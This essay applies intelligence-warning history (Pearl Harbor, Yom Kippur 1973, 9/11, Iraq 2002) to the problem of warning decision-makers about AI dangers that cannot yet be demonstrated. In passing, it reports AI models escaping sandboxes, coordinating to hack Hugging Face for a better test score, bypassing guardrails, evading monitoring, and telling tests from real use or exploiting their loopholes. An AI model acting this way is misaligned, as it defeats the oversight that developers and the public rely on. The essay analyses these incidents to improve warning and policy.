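# How to warn decision-makers about AI dangers that cannot yet be demonstrated

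## What is a warning, and why can some AI dangers not be demonstrated?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Before releasing a model, these companies, known as labs, test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Government institutes and private organisations run similar tests. The people who run all these tests are called evaluators, and their results are often inconclusive. An evaluator may suspect that a model has a dangerous capability, or expect the next model to have it, but be unable to prove either. Executives and ministers still need to hear about the possible danger early enough to act.

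Intelligence services have worked on a similar problem since the Second World War, and they call this work "warning". Johnathan Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that American agencies had used the term inconsistently, both over time and between organisations. In a longer monograph, Proctor (2024) separated three senses of warning: a mission, an act of communication and a habit of mind.

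A warning, unlike a forecast, has to be communicated. Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, treated it as an axiom in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a warning is useless if it stays in the analyst's mind. The person with the power to respond has to receive it, recognize it as a warning, and trust the analyst enough to act. Warning usually takes the form Grabo described, a series of reports and estimates that become more definite if the signs accumulate, rather than a single dramatic message.

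Jack Davis (2003), a veteran CIA analyst, added that a warning should improve a decision. He saw its purpose as limiting damage, and accurate prediction is only one way to do that. A homeowner can fit good locks without knowing which night a burglar will come. Similarly, a minister who hears that AI may soon help novices work with dangerous viruses can tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders without knowing which model will provide that help, or when. Davis's hardest case was 11 September 2001. On the public record, analysts had warned of a major al-Qaeda attack and officials had believed them, yet the government did not take protective measures that matched the warning.

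Grønning and Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, writing for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, also count a conscious and informed decision to do nothing as a success for the warner. A warning is a judgement that a serious harm may be coming, delivered to someone who can act on it while there is time.

Warnings about AI follow three main routes. Lab staff warn the executives who decide whether to train or release a model. Labs and outside evaluators warn governments. Governments warn the public, as those that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 did when they declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. Unlike an intelligence service, which warns about another country's army, a lab warns about its own product. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems.

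A person giving a warning makes two judgements that are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. After two small trials that disagreed, an evaluator might also put the chance that a model could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure at 50 percent, but with low confidence. The sensible response may then be to pay for a third trial.

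Warning can also fail in two ways. A miss is a danger that came without a warning, as when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not there, and the standard example is the American intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was a false alarm or a success. If a warning leads to precautions that work, nothing happens, and Grønning and Stenslie point out that people may then conclude that there was never any danger.

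### What AI has and has not been shown to do

By December 2026, one of the capabilities people had warned about had been demonstrated. Carter Musheno describes how this happened in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised another AI company.

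In biology, by contrast, nobody has demonstrated that AI can carry an attacker all the way to a mass-casualty weapon. In one study that Musheno describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when researchers tested mid-2025 models in a laboratory trial with 153 people, they found no significant effect on whether participants completed the multi-step work. That result cannot settle what models of late 2026 would do. Experts have since used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, synthesising nearly 300 candidates and recovering 16 viable ones, but they needed specially tuned models and a good laboratory.

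A lasting loss of human control over an AI system also remains undemonstrated. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Their evidence predates December 2025, and the July escape makes that judgement look less secure, but escaping a test environment falls far short of becoming a system that nobody can bring back under control. AI already speeds up some of the labs' research, but nobody has demonstrated runaway automation, in which models would build better models faster than people could follow.

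### Four reasons a danger may resist demonstration

Some AI dangers cannot be demonstrated because they lie in the future. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety document that accompanies the model, that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards. It reserved these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test could have confirmed that the next model would need them, because that model was not yet available to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, sets Anthropic's statement beside similar ones from OpenAI and Google. A warning of this kind is a forecast, so it should give a rough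 date and the trend behind it. It should also name an indicator, which is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that would be more likely if the danger were real than if it were not.

In other cases, the demonstration would itself be the harm. To prove conclusively that a chatbot enables a novice to make a lethal virus, someone would have to let a novice make one. Evaluators therefore work with substitutes such as written protocols. Musheno argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises and, after the recent failures of containment, should not try to. Bommasani and colleagues defend reasoning from substitutes by arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The principle is sound, but the comparison overstates how well anyone can predict harm from AI. Physicists can calculate an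 explosion from well-tested theory, while Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. A warning based on substitutes therefore has to set out each step from the substitute to the harm and mark the weak ones.

In other cases, the model exists and evaluators can test it safely, but the results are inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did much the same that year because they could not rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons. Results are inconclusive partly because they depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best possible performance. Scores vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. Models have also become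 more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a low score may not mean much. The decision-maker therefore needs to know how hard the evaluators tried and which further test would change their minds.

Finally, the evidence may exist but have to stay secret. A lab that has a transcript of a model giving working instructions for a weapon cannot publish it without also publishing the instructions. Companies may also withhold evidence to protect commercial secrets. Grabo noted that classification keeps many of the details behind intelligence warnings from the public. People who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the standing of whoever gives the warning, or on independent reviewers who have seen the evidence.

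Several of these obstacles can apply to a single danger, and arguably all of them apply to biological misuse. A decision-maker who asks for proof should still find out which ones apply, because the remedies differ. Time will show whether a forecast was right, more testing may clarify an ambiguous result, and a trusted reviewer can inspect secret information. If only the catastrophe itself would prove the danger, there is no acceptable way to get proof, and waiting for it amounts to deciding to do nothing.

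### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Bommasani and colleagues built their advice to California around an earlier statement of the dilemma, which included a stronger claim about delay, that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly.

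Intelligence analysts also face this dilemma, and they take the blame whether they wait for evidence or warn without it. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, observed that a warning delayed until the enemy is at the gate usually comes too late, and that a prediction without hard evidence may not be believed.

The dilemma is most severe when preparation takes years. The first *International AI Safety Report* described a loss-of-control scenario in which AI progresses very rapidly and "deceptive alignment" is widespread, meaning that models appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. It warned that waiting until this risk became clear might not leave enough time to do the technical work and build the institutions needed to respond. It also told policymakers to consider the cost of preparing for something that may never happen.

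Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) grants that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but it still rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. It proposes addressing some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. The researchers expect to foresee the deferred risks in time, provided that safety research speeds up in parallel. Their plan depends heavily on that condition, because it is uncertain whether the evidence will arrive before the harm.

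### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The debate over how much evidence to demand grew heated over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado similarly wanted to keep to existing regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics, led by Rishi Bommasani, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard.

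Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a run without accidents can create a false sense of security, as nine successful flights did before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. They also cited a doctor who urged Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The tobacco parallel shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, though not that everyone who makes the demand is delaying. Bommasani and colleagues also use the tobacco case, but explicitly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

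Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They also argue that reporting would lead to heavier regulation only if the information persuaded people, in answer to the objection that it is a slippery slope.

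Matthew Tokson (2024) goes further in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, favouring "maximin", the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case, where a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. But the rule gives little guidance on how much to give up for that protection, and Tokson concedes that the benefits of innovation might outweigh the harms. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser make the more modest point that not acting is itself a decision that shapes what follows.

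Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the strongest recent case for restraint in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They do not rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification when a government restricts people because of anticipated harm, especially if the burden falls on toolmakers instead of wrongdoers. They cite the American attempt to restrict encryption, which would have weakened the technology that online banking came to rely on. Courts and the executive eventually rolled back those restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most before freely downloadable models caught up. They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids.

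Resilience still requires warning, though, because someone has to tell the hospital what to prepare for. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list early warning systems among the things government should build. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already called for reducing uncertainty as a policy goal, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want from process regulation. Bommasani, too, later became a lead writer of the California report, which counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. On measures that impose little burden and produce information, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. They remain far apart on whether an undemonstrated danger can justify stopping a release, and anyone who issues a warning to stop one will need a much better case than someone seeking another month of testing.

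## Why have warnings failed when the evidence was there?

Strong evidence does not guarantee that a warning will work. Governments have suffered surprise attacks after their analysts had collected many signs of what was coming, and the United States went to war in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Four cases dominate the research on why this happens: Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, the al-Qaeda attacks of September 2001, and the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002. Each involved a different mistake, and people who deal with AI could repeat all four.

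### Pearl Harbor: signals lost in noise

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. The Americans had many warning signs. Their codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. According to the Hoover Institution, officials in Washington learned on 3 December that Japanese diplomatic posts had orders to destroy their codes, FBI agents in Honolulu saw consulate staff burning papers on 6 December, and a US destroyer found a Japanese submarine hours before the attack. An air attack on Pearl Harbor was also a known possibility. The US fleet had practised for one in its annual exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and in August 1941 a local newspaper reported that the army's commander in Hawaii saw a danger of an air raid.

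In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why the attack came as a surprise, using two terms from communications engineering. A signal is information that points to the coming event, and noise is information that does not. In passages reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she concluded that the Americans had enough relevant material but also "a plethora" of irrelevant material. Much of the noise pointed to things Japan might well have done, such as advancing into South-East Asia or Siberia. The relevant material was divided among several agencies, and secrecy kept the decoded cables from the commanders in Hawaii.

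The warnings that reached Hawaii were vague. On 27 November the navy told its Pacific commanders to treat its message as a "war warning", but it listed targets such as the Philippines and Borneo. The army commander, Walter Short, prepared for sabotage and bunched his aircraft together so that guards could watch them, which also made them easier to bomb. Washington sent a last alert by commercial telegraph, and it arrived after the attack. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

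Labs now have a noise problem too. In September, Madison Mills (2026) of Axios reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites and tried to evade monitoring. But the incidents also included failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in 1.5 percent of runs, but Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 reports.

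A few such reports may matter a great deal, as did the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July. According to Mills, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated their work on a message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. Ranking incidents by the damage they caused would be a poor way to find the next important one, because a failed attempt to disable a monitor may reveal more about future models than a successful prank. Staff at one lab also cannot see another lab's reports, much as the army and navy held different pieces of the evidence in 1941. But labs have a large advantage over Wohlstetter's analysts because they can run a test again under different conditions.

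### October 1973: signs explained away

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched most of their preparations, but its chief, Eli Zeira, and his senior analysts held to a theory that Israelis came to call "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, the theory held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force on the ground, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory therefore implied that neither country would attack while Egypt lacked those aircraft.

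The premise about Egypt came from a very good source, an Egyptian close to President Anwar Sadat, and for a time it was true. But in late 1972 Sadat stopped waiting for the aircraft and chose a more limited war, in which Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal protected by anti-aircraft missiles. The Israeli analysts kept the old premise and interpreted each new sign to fit it.

When Egyptian troops and bridging equipment moved up to the canal, the analysts saw an annual exercise. When Syria massed tanks opposite the Golan Heights, the analysts decided that the Syrians feared an Israeli attack, since Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian fighters on 13 September. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries. The analysts found this harder to explain, but thought the Soviets might have quarrelled with their Arab allies. A young intelligence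 officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the paper on. The assessment of 5 October listed the signs of an Egyptian offensive at some length but concluded that the probability of war was low.

One reason nobody overruled the analysts was a false alarm the previous spring. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) records that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more probable in May 1973 than they did in October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, who had been wrong that time, complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

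Leaders can also go wrong by trusting raw signs over the experts' theory. Betts writes that in 1974, American decision-makers contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis by chasing the latest raw reports and neglecting the refined analysis. Nor did studying the 1973 failure protect Israel from a similar mistake. Military Strategy Magazine notes the vast literature on that failure, much of it by Israelis. Yet by one account in the article from the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, Israeli intelligence assumed before October 2023 that Hamas would avoid any aggression that could bring counterattacks. Senior officers discounted reports of Hamas's preparations, although it had been practising on replicas of Israeli installations.

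The belief that AI progress will stay gradual and visible may be a conception of the same kind. It too has two premises: that capabilities will grow without sudden jumps, and that tests will show the growth in time. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, assumes that general capabilities will not jump without a comparably large increase in inputs such as computing power. There is decent evidence for the belief, such as the fairly regular trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. But a regular trend can still lead to a surprise, because a model may pass a dangerous threshold between two rounds of testing, and people outside a lab cannot see its unreleased models.

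The belief becomes dangerous when people who hold it explain away every sign against it. A sudden rise in a test score might come from leaked questions, and an escape from a sandbox from a faulty setting. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off, because it involved an unreleased model and an unusual kind of test, while other AI executives and safety researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. Those at OpenAI who see it as a one-off may be right, just as Egypt really did hold exercises in the autumn. They could make their view testable by writing down now what would refute it, such as a second coordinated break-in by a released model doing ordinary work.

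### Summer 2001: reports that never became a decision

In 2001, warnings about al-Qaeda reached the president. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later told the 9/11 Commission that "the system was blinking red" that summer. On 6 August the president's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". By the commission's count, it was the brief's thirty-sixth item on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda that year, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the country. The commission found no indication that the president and his top advisers discussed that possibility again before 11 September. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had asked in January for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, which took place on 4 September.

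At lower levels of government, agencies did not put their evidence together. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Bin Ladin might be sending followers to American flight schools. In August agents in Minneapolis became alarmed about a student pilot, Zacarias Moussaoui, who was soon in custody. The CIA had known for more than a year that a future hijacker held a US visa, but the FBI began looking for him only in late August. In *Spying Blind*, which Erik Dahl's review calls the most comprehensive academic study of these failures, Amy Zegart traces them to organisations that had not adapted to the end of the Cold War.

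Noise was again part of the reason. Most of the summer's reports gave no date, target or method, and many pointed overseas. But noise does not explain why the government did so little with the general warning, which officials had understood. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) points to the priorities of an administration that had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy and was not receptive to warnings about terrorist groups. A veteran of the Defense Intelligence Agency, writing in The Cipher Brief, adds a structural reason, which is that the analyst's job ends with the warning, the policymaker's begins with the decision, and nobody is responsible for what happens in between. The veteran proposes making a named person responsible for turning warnings into preventive action, and measuring that person's performance on it.

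Warnings about AI can easily fall into the same gap. When Anthropic published a forecast about its next model in February 2025, company policy tied such a judgement to specific measures, but the forecast did not oblige any official outside the company to decide anything. A government that receives many such documents may be well informed and still have nobody whose job is to respond.

The time for warning can also run out before anyone knows there is a threat. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020), Dahl compared the 2001 attacks with the coronavirus pandemic and noted that both the attackers and the virus were in the United States well before anyone recognised it. A dangerous capability could likewise be present in a released model for months before a user or an evaluator found it.

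### Iraq 2002: a confident warning of weapons that were not there

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on authorising war, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate they had written in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991.

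Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden parts of its programmes from inspectors in the 1990s. So when analysts found little evidence of current weapons, they inferred that Iraq had become better at hiding them. They based their claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories largely on the account of one defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed.

Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. Most agencies thought the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought that unlikely. Air force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread biological agents.

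Readers of the classified estimate could find these objections, though some were in notes apart from the main judgements. The public version, released a few days later, included much less of this disagreement. Its editors removed phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read as facts. They also cut an admission that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile, but kept an estimate of its size. The public text mentioned that some specialists doubted the purpose of the tubes, but not that the Energy Department's specialists were among them. The Senate's intelligence committee criticised these changes in 2004.

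An AI warning could lose its caveats just as easily. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes how information passes through people with different roles before it reaches decision-makers, and how mistaken perceptions can enter at several of those points. Suppose an evaluator writes that tests "could not rule out" that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Without anyone intending to mislead, a manager might summarize this as saying the model may help novices, and a minister might then hear that AI can build bioweapons.

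The parallel is even closer for inferences about concealment. Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so evaluators have good reason to distrust a low score. But anyone who counts high scores as proof of danger and low scores as proof of concealment is reasoning like the Iraq analysts, and no test result could change their mind. If a model is concealing a capability, its score should change when the test more closely resembles ordinary use, or when evaluators train the model to perform as well as it can. If repeated checks of this kind find no change, the suspicion should weaken.

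### Can warnings succeed?

Wohlstetter explains these failures mainly by the information itself, but Betts shifted the emphasis to the people who receive it. In a passage that Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts argued that decision-makers make most of the crucial mistakes, while analysts make them occasionally and intelligence collectors seldom do. He thought that decision-makers' policy premises narrow what they notice and that their workload leaves them little time to reflect.

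Betts also argued that reorganisation cannot prevent failure, because evidence stays ambiguous, judgement stays ambivalent, and reforms decay. The usual remedies bring new problems. An official devil's advocate may become a ritual that everyone ignores, and constant worst-case analysis wears out its audience. Betts noted that after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, one scholar proposed reforms to Israeli intelligence, including a central evaluation unit and more autonomy for non-military agencies. The United States already had equivalents, and its agencies had missed the attack too.

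His title calls intelligence failures "inevitable". This is persuasive if it means that some failures will always occur, but it does not follow that every failure was unavoidable or that their number cannot fall. The cases also only partly support his view of who is at fault. It fits 2001 well. In 1973, however, the head of military intelligence was among the firmest believers in the conception, and the politicians were largely following his advice. The Iraq estimate was the analysts' own mistake, although political leaders were eager to hear it and made stronger claims in public.

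Dahl reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by comparing intelligence failures with successes. He argued that attacks fail when defenders obtain precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers are willing to act on it. He rejected the idea that warnings usually fail because they get lost in noise or because nobody connects the dots. According to Air University Press's review, he therefore disputed the standard account of Pearl Harbor, in which the Americans had enough intelligence but misunderstood it.

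His contrasting case is the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. As The National WWII Museum recounts, navy codebreakers under Joseph Rochefort broke into a Japanese naval code and concluded that a major attack on Midway Island was coming. Some officers in Washington doubted the target, which the Japanese called "AF" in their messages. Rochefort's team arranged for Midway to broadcast a false report that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the codebreakers, placed his carriers in ambush and sank four Japanese carriers.

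Dahl's two conditions help explain 2001, when the government had neither precise intelligence nor very receptive leaders. They explain the other cases less well. Hours before the 1973 attack, the Egyptian source told Israel that war would begin that day. Israel's leaders believed him and ordered a mobilisation, but most of the reserves could not reach the front in time. The claims about Iraq's tubes and mobile laboratories sounded precise, and the leaders who heard them were extremely receptive. Evidently, intelligence must also be accurate and arrive early enough for decision-makers to use it.

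Jamie Sculerati, a retired air force colonel who reviewed Dahl's book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, raised a different objection. The conventional attacks in the book involve military commanders, who are used to acting on incomplete information, while the terrorist plots involve law enforcement officials, who need evidence that will stand up in court and often set aside ambiguous reports. Similarly, an AI lab's security chief may act on a suspicion that the lab's lawyers, or a regulator who expects to defend a decision in court, would find too weak.

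A bigger difficulty for AI is that precise warnings are often unavailable. Nobody can tell a minister which user of which model will attempt an attack, or when. But Grønning and Stenslie argue in their King's Centre paper that general warnings can also be actionable. A general warning from the Norwegian services that Russia wanted to acquire sensitive technology by buying companies led parliament to give the government broad powers to block such deals. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used them to stop the sale of the engine maker Bergen Engines.

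Ikani doubts that "success" and "failure" are useful labels. Her typology has separate ratings for the quality of a warning's analysis, how well the warning was communicated, and how decision-makers received it.

| Grade | Analysis | Process | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Analysts judge the threat accurately | The warning reaches decision-makers effectively | Decision-makers accept it and consider action, with time to avert or limit the harm |
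| Near success | The warning is nearly complete, with minor errors | Small delays still leave time to act | Slight ambiguity or doubt remains, but effective options exist |
| Moderate success or failure | The warning has gaps or mistaken interpretations | Delay or confusion narrows the response | Bias limits the options, but some action follows |
| Significant failure | The warning is incomplete, inaccurate or vague | It arrives too late for the full range of options | Competing interests or unclear responsibility keep action limited |
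| Complete failure | Nobody issues a meaningful warning in time | Nobody conveys a warning in time for action | Decision-makers do not understand it, lack options or cannot agree, and respond late or not at all |

A warning can do well on one measure and badly on another. American agencies correctly attributed the 2015 hacking of the Democratic National Committee to Russia, which Ikani grades as a full analytical success. But when an FBI agent phoned the committee, the switchboard put him through to the help desk, and the employee who later took his call doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee fully cooperated only after nine months of calls. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers gave their warnings in the right forum, but their European colleagues dismissed them as hawks. Researchers known for pessimism about AI may be dismissed in the same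 way.

In Britain before Covid-19, the analysis was the weak point. Officials had long ranked a pandemic among the country's top risks, but they planned for influenza. In 2018 they gave pandemic flu the maximum impact score of five, and new infectious diseases only a three. An AI warning system built entirely around biological weapons could similarly underrate other dangers.

The Iraq case exposes a weakness in the scheme, because the 2002 estimate would do badly on analysis but could still score well in the other two columns. It reached decision-makers promptly, and they accepted it. Ikani partly guards against this by counting a warning as politically successful if leaders dismiss it on its substance. It is then more useful to ask whether leaders examined the warning properly than whether they accepted it.

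People can also disagree about whether a warning succeeded. Ikani calls the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a success because the Biden administration fully accepted them, even though French and German officials did not, partly because they remembered Iraq. The Cipher Brief's contributor agrees that the analysis was right but considers the response inadequate, since governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and sent most of the weapons only after the invasion began.

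### The trouble with hindsight

Hindsight is a problem for all of these accounts, as Wohlstetter was well aware. She found that signals which later looked like unmistakable warnings of an air raid on Pearl Harbor were ambiguous in December 1941, when there was also good evidence for the wrong interpretations. In September 1941, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into zones and report which ships were in each. That looks like a request for a bombing map, but Japanese agents were also reporting on ships at Manila, Panama and Seattle. The congressional inquiry, looking back, thought that "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target.

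*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, describes experiments on hindsight bias. Researchers asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When an event had happened, people tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Heuer concluded that analysts overrate their past judgements, that their readers underrate how much they learned from the analysts, and that investigators think events were easier to foresee than they were.

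The choice of cases makes this worse, because scholars write books about the signs that preceded an attack and rarely about similar signs that preceded nothing, such as those of May 1973. Judging how well a sign predicts an attack requires both kinds of case. But this objection can go too far. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modeled what the Americans could have inferred in 1941 and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. The probability of any particular attack remained fairly low, but the possible losses were so great that the calculation might still have helped commanders.

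Schelling wrote in his foreword, in a passage that SKMurphy (2018) quotes, that people often hold back until they are certain the crisis has arrived, and by then they have usually lost the chance to act. If an AI disaster occurs, investigators will search the labs' tens of thousands of incident reports and will almost certainly find some that seem to predict it. To judge the people who read those reports fairly, investigators will have to look at what those people wrote about them at the time and at how many similar reports came to nothing.

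### Where the analogy with AI breaks

The intelligence cases are most useful for what they reveal about organisations, because people in labs and ministries can also be overwhelmed by reports or cling to an old theory. The analogy is weaker in other respects, because a lab that warns about its own model has a commercial interest in it, while the American analysts of 1941 had no such interest in the Japanese fleet. People may suspect the lab of playing down a danger to protect a release, or of exaggerating it because a frighteningly capable model sounds worth buying. Commercial pressure can also silence people inside the company, as it did when managers at a contractor overruled their engineers before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.

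The same closeness gives labs a power that intelligence services lack. A chief executive can stop a training run, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, whereas Roosevelt could not order the Japanese carriers to turn back. Labs have no such power over a competitor's model or one that anyone can download.

The cases also differ in whether intent or capability is uncertain. In 1973 the Israelis could see the Egyptian army and had to work out whether Sadat meant to use it. With biological misuse, the uncertainty is usually about capability. Some people would like to cause mass death, and evaluators have to work out whether a model would enable them to. There is no attack date to discover or order to intercept. Iraq is the closest of the four cases, because analysts were also trying to establish whether a hidden capability existed, and it is the one in which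 they raised a false alarm. AI evaluators are better placed than those analysts were, since the lab has the model they need to inspect.

As Betts notes, a warning may also lead an enemy to call off an attack because he has lost the advantage of surprise. A warning does not remove a model's capability, so evaluators can go on testing for it. This contrast is less sharp when models act on their own. Many of the incidents Mills describes involve what models tend to do when a rule or a monitor stands in their way. Those tendencies are more like an enemy's intentions than his weapons.

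Finally, intelligence scholars have about eighty years of cases to study, although these lean towards failures because, as Ikani notes, successes are less visible and often stay secret. AI has had no comparable catastrophe and only a few years of formal warnings. Military analysts know from experience that an army needs bridging equipment to cross a canal, but AI evaluators have no similar list of signs that precede a disaster. Developers also replace their models so often that lessons about one may not apply to the next. The labs' incident reports can show how often models try to escape a sandbox, but not how often such attempts lead to something much worse.

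## How can incomplete evidence be turned into an estimate?

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies used a method called indications and warning to judge from incomplete evidence whether another country was about to attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) traces the method to about 1948, when the agencies began listing what the Soviet Union might do before it started a war. Grabo wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, and most of her examples involve troops and tanks, but the reasoning applies to other dangers. An analyst imagines how the danger would come about, lists the signs that would appear along the way, watches for them, and judges how strongly each one distinguishes danger from safety.

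### From an imagined danger to a list of signs

Any country that plans to attack has to supply its troops, move them or put them on alert, and give the order. Analysts can infer this from logic and history. Grabo also drew on a country's military doctrine and on how it behaved in recent crises, which she thought no amount of theory could replace. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, analysts refined their lists of Soviet preparations. AI evaluators have hardly any crises to learn from, so their lists will contain more guesses.

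An estimate can start with what an attacker still lacks. In his CSIS primer, Musheno compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state laboratory has staff, equipment and materials, while a novice may have none of them, so the same model can help them by very different amounts. For a novice who wants to make a virus, an evaluator might list signs such as these: the model spots mistakes in laboratory protocols that trained biologists miss, novices who use it complete bench work that other novices cannot, and companies that sell synthetic DNA receive more suspicious orders from people with no scientific background.

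Grabo's lists might divide "mobilisation" into a dozen separate items, including some that nobody was likely to detect. She warned that even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the items on a good list, and that intelligence collectors see only a fraction of those. A mostly empty checklist is therefore weak evidence of safety. The agencies also stopped sorting signs into early and late ones. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised in early May, while preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took only days.

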